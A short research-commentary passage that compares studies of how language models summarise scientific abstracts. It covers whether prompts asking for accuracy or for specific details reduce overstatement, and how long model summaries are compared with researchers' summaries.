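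Advice about prompts doesn't always carry over from one study to another. Liu and colleagues found that detailed instructions improved the models' summaries, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy mostly made overstatement worse. This may be because the detailed instructions specified what to include, while the request for accuracy only specified what to avoid. Asking a model to state a trial's sample, dose and length might therefore work better than asking it to be accurate, and researchers could easily test this on the same abstracts.

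The models' one-sentence summaries of papers averaged 25 to 38 words, compared with 22 for the researchers' summaries. This also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that models write simpler sentences than people, although they measured grammar rather than length, and a long sentence can have a simple structure. The format may matter too, because a model that tries to fit a whole abstract into one sentence has to make that sentence long.
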